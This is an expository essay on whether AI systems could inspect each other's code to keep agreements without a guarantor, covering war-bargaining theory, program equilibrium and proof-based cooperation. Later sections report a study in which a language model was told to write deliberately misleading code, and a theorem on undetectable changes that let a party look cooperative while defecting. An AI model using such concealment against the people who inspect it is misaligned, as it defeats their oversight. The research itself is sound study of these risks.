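# Inspection of AI internals as a substitute for outside guarantors of agreements

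## What a guarantor does, and the proposal to do without one

A guarantor is a third party strong enough to make the parties to an agreement keep it, or to protect one of them when the other breaks it. Courts backed by police do this for commercial contracts, and foreign armies have sometimes done it for peace treaties. Many agreements have no guarantor, and some are never made for that reason. Since at least 2009, writers on artificial intelligence have suggested that AI systems could manage without one, because a program, unlike a person, can be opened and read. If each system inspected the other before acting and based its conduct on what it found, the two might keep a deal that neither would make on a promise alone. Whether inspection can replace a guarantor depends on what guarantors do, and much of the evidence on that comes from the study of war.

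### Why parties turn down deals they would prefer

War destroys things that both sides value, so for almost any war, some settlement would have left both better off. Suppose two states dispute a territory, the first would win a war with probability 0.6, and each side would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the territory by fighting. War is then worth 0.5 of the territory to the first state and 0.3 to the second. Any division that gives the first state between 0.5 and 0.7 is better than war for both.

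Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked what stops rational states from agreeing on such a division. The lack of a world government to forbid fighting, which is the usual answer, does not by itself explain why they would choose something so costly. Fearon gives two main reasons. First, states hide their strength and resolve, and have reason to misrepresent both to get better terms. Second, even states that hide nothing may face a commitment problem, in which a deal both sides prefer to conflict fails because one side will later gain by breaking it and cannot bind itself not to. Fearon allowed that indivisible stakes could also prevent agreement, but found this explanation less convincing. Powell (2006) later argued that those cases are also commitment problems.

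Fearon illustrates the problem with two gunslingers who have no sheriff to enforce an agreement between them. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefers a quiet life to an open gunfight. Both would welcome a bargain to leave each other alone, but neither can believe the other's promise to keep it. Repeated dealings often sustain cooperation between people who don't trust each other, but they don't help here because a gunslinger who wrongly trusts the other may be killed before they deal again.

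Game theorists call a situation with this structure a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each of two players either cooperates or defects, and neither can bind itself beforehand. In numbers, with the row player's payoff first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Defecting earns one point more than cooperating whatever the other player does (3 rather than 2 if the other cooperates, 0 rather than −1 if the other defects). So both players defect and get 0 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

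The problem can also arise more slowly, when one side is gaining strength, and Fearon thinks this version has been more common in history. Suppose a declining state and a rising state divide a prize worth 1 every year, and each year's prize counts for 90 per cent of the one before, so that the whole stream is worth 10. The rising state would win a war today with probability 0.3, and from next year with probability 0.8. War reduces each side's payoff by 1. If the declining state attacks now, it can expect 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6, and the rising state can expect 2. A permanent split of 65 to 35 in the declining state's favour would give them 6.5 and 3.5, so both should accept it. But from next year the rising state can demand 90 per cent, because the declining state would do no better by fighting. Even if the rising state gives up the whole of this year's prize, the declining state ends with only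 1.9, so it attacks now. In general, it attacks whenever δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)², where p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of victory before and after the shift, δ is the weight on next year's payoff, and c is the amount by which war reduces the declining state's payoff.

In this example, each side knows the other's strength and wishes exactly, and the rising state may sincerely want the 65–35 split today. Looking inside a counterpart could solve a problem of hidden information, but even a perfectly accurate view of what the rising state wants now would not help its rival, which needs to see something that will still bind the rising state next year.

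### What changes when an outsider steps in

Civil wars are a hard test of this reasoning because the two sides cannot retreat behind a border after making peace. They have to merge into one state with one army, so each gives up the weapons it could have used to punish the other for cheating. Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, examined 41 civil wars that ended between 1940 and 1990. In six of them an outside power promised to protect the parties while they carried out the terms, and all six ended in a settlement that, by Walter's coding, lasted at least five years. Two of the other 35 wars ended in such a settlement. A fairer comparison includes only the seventeen wars in which the parties negotiated seriously, where settlements lasted in all six cases with a guarantee and in two of the eleven without one. Those two exceptions, Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970,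 fit the theory rather well, since neither war had organised partisan armies to disband.

Six cases are few, and one of them is doubtful. Walter counts the Lebanese settlement of 1976 as lasting, but historians commonly date the end of that country's civil war to 1990. Guarantors may also have picked wars that were about to end anyway. Walter's best reply comes from agreements that collapsed. In Uganda in December 1985, the parties had already settled how to share offices and form a joint army. Britain and Canada then declined to join the peacekeeping force, and nobody carried out the terms. In Chad in 1979, a government of national unity took office, the promised African force did not arrive on schedule, and the government fell apart within months. Walter's later book, *Committing to Peace*, which extends the count to 1992, also locates the difficulty in carrying out agreements. About 62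 per cent of negotiations produced a signed bargain, but the parties never implemented almost half of these.

The main later qualification is that guarantors may not need the threat of force to be effective. In 1997 Walter held that only peacekeepers backed by a promise of force help to end a war; the book speaks more loosely of third parties that "enforce or verify". The political scientist Virginia Page Fortna studied 60 civil wars that reached a ceasefire between 1989 and 2000, and Columbia Magazine's *Pay for Peace* reports that peacekeeping helped whether the missions were heavily armed or only observed. GSDRC's *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?*, a summary of Fortna's earlier work, estimates that multidimensional missions cut the risk of renewed war by more than half and enforcement missions by just under half. Only one of those estimates is statistically significant by itself, so they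 cannot be used to rank the types of mission. The same summary notes that peacekeepers who come by consent tend to go to the harder cases, which is evidence against the suspicion that outsiders choose easy ones.

Matanock (2017), in *How Does International Intervention Work?*, found that in United Nations peacekeeping data from 1989 to 2012, monitoring combined with rewards for compliance was associated with lasting peace more consistently than military coercion was. Matanock and Lichtenheld (2022), in *How Does International Intervention Work to Secure Peace Settlements After Civil Conflicts?*, describe these rewards as political, economic and legal. This offers some encouragement to anyone who hopes to replace soldiers with inspection, but the outsider in this account also controls something the parties want and can withhold it from one that cheats.

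### The guarantor's four jobs

A single guarantor often does four separate jobs: it detects breaches, punishes them, protects a party while it is exposed, and settles disputes about what the terms mean.

Detection and punishment can partly substitute for each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, defecting always gains one point, so a guarantor makes cooperation the better choice for both players if the chance of catching a defector, multiplied by the fine, exceeds 1. The fine must be above 1 if the guarantor catches every defector, and above 10 if it catches one in ten. A guarantor that detects every defection but cannot punish any does not change the payoffs, unless its warning lets the injured party respond in time.

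Shelter is needed because a fine on the winner does not help a party that the breach has destroyed. In Zimbabwe in 1979, the rebel Patriotic Front signed only after Britain agreed to send 1,200 Commonwealth soldiers, some of them to the assembly areas where the rebel fighters were to gather. Robert Mugabe, one of the rebel leaders, later called this the vital element because it kept the Rhodesian army from attacking those camps. Walter argues that the sides cannot avoid the exposed period by disarming in small alternating steps, because however small the steps, at some point a party can no longer defend itself, and its opponent need only wait for that point. In the table, shelter raises the betrayed player's −1 towards 0. It also lowers the betrayer's 3 when the prize was the victim's destruction.

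Disputes about meaning arise even between parties that intend to comply. A treaty may call for the surrender of heavy weapons by a certain date without saying what counts as heavy, or what happens if a bridge is out. Walter observes that groups in the exposed period become hypersensitive to the smallest violation, so a party may mistake an honest delay for a breach and restart the war. Courts routinely settle such disputes over contracts. Parties can also disagree about whether a program does what they agreed to, even though it will do exactly what its instructions produce.

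### Parties with nobody above them

Walter argues that a credible guarantor needs a stake of its own in the outcome, enough force to punish whichever side cheats, and a visible sign of resolve, such as troops already in place. An AI system that buys parts for a manufacturer has such a guarantor indirectly, because the supplier can take the manufacturer to court. The most powerful parties have none, because nobody has the force to punish them. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* considers a future in which several advanced AI systems coexist, none has a decisive advantage, and no outside law binds them all. States that bargain or fight through AI systems are in this position from the start. No outside party can enforce a treaty between two great powers, whether people or machines carry it out.

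AI may also cause the shifts in strength that make Fearon's problem acute. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the bargaining model to conflict between humans and AI systems. He argues that sudden jumps in AI capability would make it hard for either side to trust a bargain, since both can expect its terms to change. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* uses Fearon to argue that pre-emptive war is a significant risk before one state develops superintelligent AI. These are inferences from a model, and nobody has observed such a case, but they suggest that the agreements that most need a guarantor could be the least likely to have one.

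The parties could try to build a guarantor. Leskelä discusses an arbitrator system with far more computing power than any of the parties, built jointly so that none could secretly bias it. It would judge whether a party's stated intentions were genuine but would not need to punish anyone. Leskelä doubts that the gains from better agreements would justify the resources needed to build it, and nobody knows how large the advantage in computing power would have to be. Researchers have struggled for years to emulate even the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Chains of trust would take fewer resources but would still rely on a third party, as the arbitrator scheme does. If A and B understand each other because they share components, and B and C understand each other because they share a history, then B can vouch for A and C to each other.

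### Inspection in place of courts

In 2009 the cryptographer Wei Dai argued for dispensing with the third party. If AIs could verify each other's source code, the written instructions that a program follows, they could enforce agreements among themselves, possibly with more assurance than a court provides. They would do this through conditional commitments, which are binding rules such as "I cooperate if your program has this property, and otherwise I do not". Suppose that a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma submits a program that cooperates only with programs that will cooperate in return. An opponent who defects now gets 0 instead of 3, while one who cooperates gets 2, so the temptation to defect is removed without a fine. Game theorists study such arrangements under the name of program equilibrium. Dai preferred to picture the AIs merging into one machine that they had built under each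 other's supervision, and conjectured that this would make the same agreements possible.

When a critic objected that the scheme did nothing to help the AIs reach an agreement, Dai agreed and said he was trying to eliminate courts, not bargaining. He also acknowledged that he was assuming the necessary technology existed. The scheme solves Fearon's problem only if the code doesn't change after the other party reads it. A rival gains nothing from reading the rising state's program if that state can install a new one next year.

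Another difficulty is that the source code of a present-day neural network does not state its goals or its way of deciding, as one could imagine an AI's code doing in 2009. The code mostly describes how to multiply and add, and the system's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers produced by training, of which there are often many billions. Leskelä expected advanced systems built this way to be messy and opaque, much as human brains are, which would limit how well they could understand one another. They might even be worse at it than people, who share an evolutionary history and have adapted to living with each other, whereas two AI systems may have been trained quite differently.

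Leskelä does not regard this as final. Systems that would benefit from being trusted would have a motive to redesign themselves to be easier to inspect, so even if early systems are poor at making credible commitments, their successors might be good at it. But a system could secretly arrange something in its surroundings before the redesign, and a more capable party might find ways to hide its intentions from a less capable one. Success would also carry a risk, because a system that can credibly promise to cooperate can usually also make credible threats.

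Anyone judging whether an agreement of this kind will hold therefore needs answers to several questions:

1. Can a party write a commitment that depends on the other's program, rewards cooperation and leaves no opening for a cheat?
2. How often can the inspection be wrong before the commitment stops being worth making?
3. Can an inspector tell from a neural network's weights what the network will do?
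4. If not, can the parties act through a program small enough to read, or through one that they build together?
5. How does a party know that the system it inspected is the one now acting?
6. Who vouches for the hardware on which that system runs?
7. What does a party put at risk by letting a rival look inside it?
8. Which of the guarantor's four jobs does all this leave undone?

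## Writing a commitment that depends on the other party's program

Two people who each say "I'll cooperate if you will" have not yet agreed on anything, because each is waiting for the other. A program that reads another program before acting can get stuck the same way. Game theorists know three ways to avoid this. A program can compare the other's text with its own, run the other to see what it does, or search for a proof of what it will do. Each method can make cooperation stable between parties that meet only once and have no court to enforce their agreement. The methods differ mainly in how much the parties must arrange beforehand and how thoroughly one program must analyze the other.

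### The program game

In a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing a move. Each program receives the other's text as input and cooperates or defects for its player. The players submit at the same time, and neither can swap programs after seeing the other's. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) built the idea on John von Neumann's observation in the 1940s that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that another program can read.

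If run(A, B) is the move that program A makes after reading program B, then players who submit A and B receive the payoffs for the moves run(A, B) and run(B, A). The pair is a program equilibrium if neither player could get a higher payoff by changing only its own program. Every program must also halt and output a move whatever it reads, because the game has no outcome if one program runs forever.

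The payoffs are those in the Prisoner's Dilemma table above. Letting the programs read each other adds cooperative equilibria, but mutual defection remains an equilibrium because no program can do better than defect against one that always defects.

Tennenholtz imagines a shared computer that runs both programs. He points out that the computer needs no authority over the players, since it only works out which moves the programs output. The players must still trust it to run the programs they submitted and trust each other to make the resulting moves, and the theory assumes that they do.

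### Comparing texts

Tennenholtz's solution to the Prisoner's Dilemma is a very short program:

> If the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.

If both players submit this program, the texts match and each player gets 2. If one player submits anything else, the other player's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 0, so neither gains by switching. Caspar Oesterheld, who studies program games at Carnegie Mellon University, said in an interview with Filan (2026), *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, that several researchers had found this program independently, the earliest in about 1984.

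It is also easy to break. Suppose the second player submits the same program but adds a comment, "final version", which the computer ignores when it runs the code. The two texts no longer match, so both programs defect and both players get 0, although neither meant to cheat. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, makes this objection and adds that a program in Python would never cooperate with one in C++. The failure is at least safe, since the players miss out on the 2 they could have had but neither risks the −1.

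Parties can avoid the problem by agreeing on the exact text in advance, as states do with a treaty. This helps less when the programs also serve other purposes. The purchasing systems of two rival firms, for example, contain different goals and data, so their texts will not match even if both firms are willing to cooperate.

### Running the opponent

A more forgiving program would respond to what its opponent does, regardless of how the opponent is written. The obvious way to do this is to run the opponent's program and copy its move. This works against a program that always cooperates or always defects. But when two of these copying programs meet, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on, so neither ever outputs a move.

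Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, stops the loop with a small amount of chance:

> With probability e, cooperate without looking. Otherwise, run the opponent's program on my text and copy its move.

Suppose that e = 0.05 and both players submit this program. The first program usually runs the second, which usually runs a new copy of the first, and so on. Each run has a 5 per cent chance of cooperating at once without starting another run, so the chain is certain to end. It contains 1/e = 20 runs on average, and fewer than one chain in a hundred exceeds 100 runs. The last run to start cooperates, and each earlier run copies the move of the run it started. The two programs therefore always cooperate, even if one contains an added comment.

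To see what a cheat could gain, let p be the probability that the opponent cooperates after reading this program. The opponent receives the same input in the simulation as in the real game, so it cannot behave well in one and badly in the other except by chance. The simulating program then cooperates with probability e + (1 − e)p. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, a player gains 3 when the other side cooperates and gives up 1 by cooperating itself, so the opponent can expect

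3[e + (1 − e)p] − p = 3e + p(2 − 3e).

A constant defector has p = 0 and earns only 3e, which is 0.15 when e is 0.05. A program that always cooperates earns 2. The payoff rises with p as long as e is below 2/3, so cooperating is the best reply, and two copies of the simulating program form an equilibrium. Against a constant defector, the simulating program loses only e on average, or 0.05 here.

A smaller e reduces what a defector earns, but the program takes longer to run. With e at 0.001, a defector earns 0.003, and the average chain has a thousand runs that nearly all repeat the same step. Filan called this wasteful. Oesterheld agreed, but suggested that software could recognise the pattern and work out the result without doing every run.

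Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a repeated-game strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. The blind cooperation corresponds to the opening move, and the simulation to the previous round. He shows that other repeated-game strategies can be converted into programs in the same way and keep their properties. This provides some of what Fearon's gunslingers lack, because the programs simulate the whole history of dealings before anybody moves.

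Filan also complained that the program cooperates even with an opponent that always cooperates, when it could defect and get a payoff of 3. Oesterheld was less sure that this is a fault. A strategic opponent might choose at random between a program that always cooperates and others that first check how you treat such a program, so exploiting an opponent that seems to always cooperate can be a mistake. He conceded that this argument is much weaker when the opponent is an inanimate object that nobody designed to play a game.

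A party can simulate its opponent's program without understanding it. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) study simulation in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* partly for this reason, since it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. But the simulating party needs a complete working copy of the opponent's program and the computing power to run it repeatedly.

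### Searching for a proof

A program can also reason about its opponent without running it. DupocBot, whose name stands for "defect unless proof of cooperation", works like this:

> Search every proof of up to k characters for one showing that the opponent will cooperate with me. If there is one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.

The proofs use a fixed set of logical rules, such as those of Peano Arithmetic, a standard theory of the whole numbers that can also express statements about programs. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) show in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that no opponent can exploit DupocBot. It cooperates only after finding a proof that the opponent will cooperate, and if the rules prove only true statements, the opponent does cooperate. A player facing DupocBot can therefore never collect the 3 and gets at most 2.

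The outcome is much less obvious when two DupocBots face each other. Each will cooperate only if it finds a proof that the other will, so it looks as if both searches should run out and both programs defect. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, and about 95 per cent predicted that both would defect.

If k is large enough, both DupocBots find a proof and cooperate. The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a logical system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P itself. The statement "these two DupocBots cooperate" meets this condition because finding a proof of it would make the programs cooperate.

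Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, used Löb's theorem to obtain cooperation between idealised programs with no limit on their search, which no real computer could run. Critch proved a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and suppose a proof system can prove, for all k above some point, that if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. If f(k) grows fast enough compared with the logarithm of k, the system can also prove p(k) for every sufficiently large k. For DupocBot, p(k) is "two DupocBots with limit k cooperate" and f(k) is k, which grows fast enough.

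The argument behind the theorem goes roughly as follows, where a "short" proof is one that fits comfortably within the limit k.

1. Logic allows sentences that refer to themselves. Let Ψ be the sentence "If this sentence has a short proof, then both programs cooperate."
2. Suppose that Ψ has a short proof. Checking that proof shows that Ψ has one, and this fact together with Ψ implies that both programs cooperate. So there is also a proof, only somewhat longer, that both programs cooperate.
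3. Each program is searching for just such a proof and will cooperate when it finds one. So if Ψ has a short proof, both programs cooperate. But that is what Ψ asserts, so these steps have proved Ψ.
4. The proof of Ψ barely lengthens as k grows, because the only part that changes is the number k itself. For a large enough k it is therefore short, and by Ψ both programs cooperate.

Neither program moves first or cooperates without proof. They also don't need the same text or the same limit. Critch proves that any two programs will cooperate if each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will, provided both limits are large enough. DupocBot even cooperates with programs that use a weaker test, such as searching for a proof that "if I cooperate, so will my opponent". *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that a program with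 this weaker test and the simulating program will also cooperate with each other, because the first can easily prove that the second will copy its cooperation. Parties that want to cooperate therefore don't have to agree on a method beforehand.

The table gives each program's payoff, followed by its opponent's, with e at 0.05 and a large k.

| | Always cooperates | Always defects | Exact copy | Copy with a comment added |
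|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Compares texts** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Runs the opponent** | 2, 2 | −0.05, 0.15 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Searches for a proof (DupocBot)** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

DupocBot has the best record in the table, but it requires the most from both sides. It cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will, so it defects against an opponent that would cooperate but whose code is too tangled to analyse. The search is also extremely slow, because going through all possible proofs in alphabetical order takes a time that grows exponentially with their length. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem doesn't depend on the order, so the programs could start with the proof that two DupocBots cooperate and finish in a fraction of a second. This works only for opponents that somebody foresaw, so it brings back some of the need for prior arrangement.

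Critch and colleagues think human organisations might use the same reasoning. Two companies could inspect each other's rules and staff, then sign a statement predicting that both will cooperate. The prediction would come true because each company already had a policy of cooperating once it knew the other would. The statement would not be a contract and would add no means of enforcement. The suggestion assumes that the policies stay as the inspectors found them, but a board can change a policy after the inspectors leave. Fearon's rising state presents the same difficulty.

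### When the search comes up empty

The same logic can also produce mutual defection. CupodBot, for "cooperate unless proof of defection", searches for a proof that its opponent will defect. It defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise, so it never exploits its opponent. Two CupodBots still defect against each other when k is large, contrary to what most people would expect, because a proof that they both defect would cause them both to defect.

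Critch and colleagues conjectured that when DupocBot meets CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, but their argument from symmetry had a gap. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, closed the gap for a particular proof system, in which swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. Since CupodBot is DupocBot with the two words swapped, the two programs must make opposite moves. DupocBot cannot be the one that cooperates, because it would then be exploited. So DupocBot defects and gets 3, while CupodBot cooperates and gets −1, whatever the value of k.

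Duclaux and colleagues wrote the result in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. AI agents wrote most of the code, which is about 159,000 lines long. The team proved what the programs do because running the searches would be impractical.

In this match, DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot will cooperate, and CupodBot searches for a proof that DupocBot will defect. Both statements are true, but each is true only because a search found nothing, so neither has a proof within the limit. To predict CupodBot's move, DupocBot would have to prove that CupodBot's search fails.

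A proof that a search fails can be longer than the proofs the search covers. Duclaux and colleagues show this with a contrary program that searches for a proof, at most k characters long, that it will defect. The program cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. It can't find one, because it would then cooperate and the proof would be wrong, so it defects. If the search's failure could be proved within k characters, that would amount to a short proof that the program defects, which the search would have found.

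Nobody knows how much longer such proofs generally have to be. The question reduces to an unsolved problem in logic, which is whether a system can prove, in about n characters, that it has no proof of a contradiction in n characters or fewer. The outcomes of some simple matches depend on the answer. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that cooperates with everyone except an exact copy of CupodBot. It cooperates with DupocBot, but only after checking that its opponent is not CupodBot. It is still unknown whether DupocBot can prove that the program cooperates, and so cooperate in return.

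A party that wants others to trust its program should write it to cooperate on the basis of something it finds. The other side may be unable to verify a rule such as "cooperate unless there is some reason to refuse" in time, even if the party means it sincerely.

### Many stable bargains, some of them unfair

In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is clear what the parties should agree on, but in most real bargains they can dispute who gets how much. In those bargains, conditional programs can make almost too many outcomes stable. Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem, a result that describes all the payoffs that can be stable. A player's threat point is the most it can secure when everyone else tries to hold its payoff down. Any outcome that the players can reach by their own, possibly random, choices is stable if it gives each of them at least its threat point.

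The proof extends the program that compares texts. Everyone submits a program that lists a move and a punishment for each player. If all the texts match, the programs make the listed moves. If one player's text differs, the others' programs punish that player.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma the threat point is 0, because a player can always defect, and the worst its opponent can then do is defect too. Oesterheld gave Filan the example of a deal in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates 60 per cent of the time. With the payoffs used here, the first gets 3 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.8 and the second gets 3 − 0.6 = 2.4. The deal is stable because the second player's program always defects if the first player submits any other program, so the first player would then get at most 0. The second player could even cooperate only slightly more than a third of the time. It would then get nearly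 2.67 and the first player would get just above 0, which still gives the first player no reason to submit a different program.

Kalai and co-authors proved a related theorem for two-player games in a 2007 working paper, *A Commitment Folk Theorem*, and a 2010 journal article. In their model, players may take part without committing, and those who commit can coordinate their random choices. For example, two parties that need to meet but prefer different places could commit to a joint coin toss, whereas separate tosses would often send them to different places. Others have applied conditional commitments to the release of private information, as in *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure*.

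These theorems show that mutual inspection can enforce almost any bargain, but they do not predict which one the parties will make. Suppose each player submits a program that accepts only the 60 per cent deal in its own favour. The texts differ, so both programs defect and both players get 0. A party that can commit first, or that cares less about a breakdown, may be able to force an unfair deal on the other, and inspection will then enforce that deal as firmly as a fair one.

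There is some evidence that good outcomes can still prevail when many programs compete. Duclaux and colleagues took eight programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot, a constant cooperator and a constant defector, and worked out the outcome of every pairing. The resulting game has three groups of equilibria. In the first, everybody cooperates and gets 2. In the second, everybody defects and gets 0. The third is a single mixed equilibrium in which each player gets 1.5. They then simulated populations in which the more successful programs became more common. Every population they tried ended in full cooperation, as did 97.5 per cent of those drawn from a larger set of ten programs.

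DupocBot appeared in every fully cooperative equilibrium, with a probability of at least one in nine. This is encouraging, but each program in these simulations can read all of its opponent's code. The game also offers only one way to cooperate, so the simulations do not show how parties would choose between a fair division and an unfair one.

### What happens when people and language models write the programs

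The first attempts to apply the idea went badly. In 2013 members of the online forum LessWrong ran a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament in which every program received its opponent's source code. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026), the top three finishers ignored the code and played at random. The organisers of a later tournament made it easier for programs to simulate one another safely. Oesterheld remembers a contest, which he dates to about 2014, in which many programs searched their opponent's code for particular words. He believes the winner contained those words and defected anyway.

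Filan entered a more recent tournament on Manifold, a prediction market. Entrants wrote short JavaScript programs, and programs that ran for too long were disqualified. Many programs searched the opponent's code for a line that, on its own, would mean "I will cooperate with you". Filan admits that this makes little sense, since a line of code can be present without ever running, but it was better than nothing for a program that could do so little analysis. He realised afterwards that, because each entrant could submit three programs, it would have been better to submit one real contender and two helpers that cooperated with it and defected against everyone else.

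These contests tested what amateurs could write under tight limits. Language models can inspect programs differently, by reading the code and predicting what it will probably do. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested twelve models on 239 programs that researchers had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each model read each program and predicted whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6 per cent of the time. Replacing nearly all the names in the code with meaningless strings lowered its score only to 84.2 per cent. The models did worse on programs that involve chance.

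Newer models are much better at reading code, so the scores probably understate what is now possible. But the test was easier than real inspection in one respect, because the programs came from a research library and their authors had no reason to deceive a reader. Scrambling the names makes code harder to follow but does not make it deceptive.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's second experiment did include deception. They used Kimi K2, a Chinese model with public weights, to write programs for two games. The games were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins. In the Coin Game, a player gains one point for taking a coin of its own colour and loses two when its opponent takes a coin of that colour. Each program played for ten rounds and could read its opponent's code as it ran. The model then saw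 the opponent's program and the results, and wrote a new program. It did this ten times in each of ten runs.

The researchers gave the model one of three instructions: to maximise its score, to do so without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, or to do so using deception where that helped, for instance by writing misleading code. Another language model, GPT-4o, classified the tactics in each program. Programs written under the deceptive instruction contained the most attempts at exploitation, and only that instruction produced a notable number of feints, meaning programs that seemed designed mainly to mislead.

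Deceptive players took some points from cooperative ones but did not do much better than their opponents overall. In simulated populations where successful types spread, the plain score-maximisers drove out both other types in the Coin Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperators and a population of deceivers were both stable, and the starting mix determined which one emerged.

This is weak evidence about commitments that depend on code, because the players met repeatedly and many programs simply responded to how their opponent had behaved. The programs relied on reading the opponent's code much more in the first of the ten stages than afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they settled on simple variants of tit for tat, which need no inspection. A party that could lose everything in a single betrayal has no such history to respond to.

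Glass uses plain-English documents as strategies instead of code. In the Open-Strategy Dictator Game, one player, the dictator, has 60 units and either splits them equally with the other player or keeps them all. A language model reads both players' documents and decides what the dictator's document requires. Glass entered nine strategies, and each acted as dictator towards every strategy, including itself, for a total of 81 decisions. The judge was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. When two other models judged the same cases, GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with it on 79 and Claude Fable 5 on 78.

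A strategy called Mirror, which shares with anyone who would share with it, won with 59.06 points. A strategy that shares with cooperators but punishes those who are generous to everyone came a close second with 59.01. Always sharing earned 48.08, and always taking came last with 40.43. The scoring favors cooperators, because receiving a share adds about five times as many points as giving one takes away. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, the ratio is only three to one.

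Glass also found two stable populations when selection on the strategies was strong. About 80 per cent of starting points led to a population made up almost entirely of conditional cooperators, which drive out the unconditionally generous. The rest led to a mixture in which the generous survive, because a strategy called Chivalry treats each player as that player would treat an innocent. Each camp punishes the other for how it treats the generous. All nine documents are open about their aims, so the experiment does not show how well a language model would handle a document written to mislead it.

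The judge affected these results more than is apparent from the scores. When Mirror meets Mirror, each should share if the other would share. Both sharing and both taking fit that rule equally well, and nothing in the documents determines which should happen. Oesterheld's program resolves this by cooperating unconditionally with a small probability, and DupocBot does so by Löb's theorem. In Glass's game the language model chose sharing, which he describes as a feature of the arena and not of the strategies. The judge also decided what the documents meant, and the three models disagreed precisely where the wording was vague, for example over whether a strategy counted as reciprocal. Parties that write their commitments in ordinary language would thus depend on an interpreter they both trust, and interpreting the terms is one of the jobs a guarantor would otherwise do.

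## How accurate the inspection must be

Every program in the previous section reads its opponent's full text without error. Real parties will usually see less. A company may let others question its model without releasing the weights, or two systems may have no information about each other except that the same firm built both. Imperfect inspection can still sustain an agreement, depending on how easily a cheat can look honest and how much harm each mistake does.

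### Seeing a belief instead of the code

Duclaux and colleagues extend the program game to cases where programs may have only partial information about each other. Each program receives a belief about the other, which is a list of programs the other might be, with a probability for each. The program the other player submitted fully determines this belief. If the belief always puts all its probability on the true program, the game is the same as in the previous section. If the belief is the same whatever the other player submits, the game is the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma.

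A program then needs a rule for acting on its belief, and Duclaux and colleagues use a cut-off called caution. The program adds up the probabilities of the listed opponents it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total reaches the cut-off. Suppose it assigns a probability of 70 per cent to a program it would cooperate with and 30 per cent to one that always defects. It cooperates if its caution is 0.6 and defects if its caution is 0.8. Even DupocBot, which cooperates only on proof and cannot be exploited under full sight, can be exploited when it acts on such a belief, because the real opponent may not be one of the programs it considers likely.

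Much cruder information can be enough. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld et al., 2022), each program receives only one number, a noisy measure of how different the two programs are. In the paper's simplest example, each player chooses a threshold, and its program cooperates if the measured difference is no higher than that threshold. This difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player.

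If both players choose a threshold of 1, the gap is 0, the measurement never exceeds 1, and both always cooperate. If one of them lowers its threshold to 0.9 to defect slightly more often, the gap becomes 0.1, so its own program cooperates 80 per cent of the time and its opponent's 90 per cent. With the payoffs used here, it gains 0.2 by cooperating less but loses 0.3 because its opponent also cooperates less, which leaves it 0.1 worse off.

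The kind of error matters as well as its size. When players gain only twice as much from the other's cooperation as they lose by cooperating, and the errors follow a bell curve, the players in this example can cooperate at most half the time in equilibrium. But *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* also contains a proof that a signal with just two values can support every cooperative outcome that full access to the code can, provided the signal changes when the players' conduct does. A signal that never changes supports no new outcomes. Somebody must also make the number credible. One suggestion is a mediator, which would bring back a third party, though with a much smaller job than a court's.

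### Changes that leave no trace

An undetectable deviation changes what a system will do without changing anything the other party can observe. Duclaux and colleagues consider a player who can always make one. This means that for any program the player might submit, any belief that program might receive and any move the player would prefer, there is another program that makes the preferred move and that the opponent can't distinguish from the original. They prove that if both players can do this, the stable outcomes are exactly those of the game without inspection. The theorem covers equilibria in which each player submits one definite program instead of picking at random.

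The proof is short. Suppose that two programs cooperate with each other and that the pair is an equilibrium.

1. The first program cooperates after receiving some belief about the second. By assumption, the first player could have submitted a look-alike that defects on receiving that same belief.
2. The second program can respond only to what it observes. The look-alike gives it the same input as before, so it still cooperates.
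3. The first player now gets 3 instead of 2. Switching pays, so the original pair was not an equilibrium.

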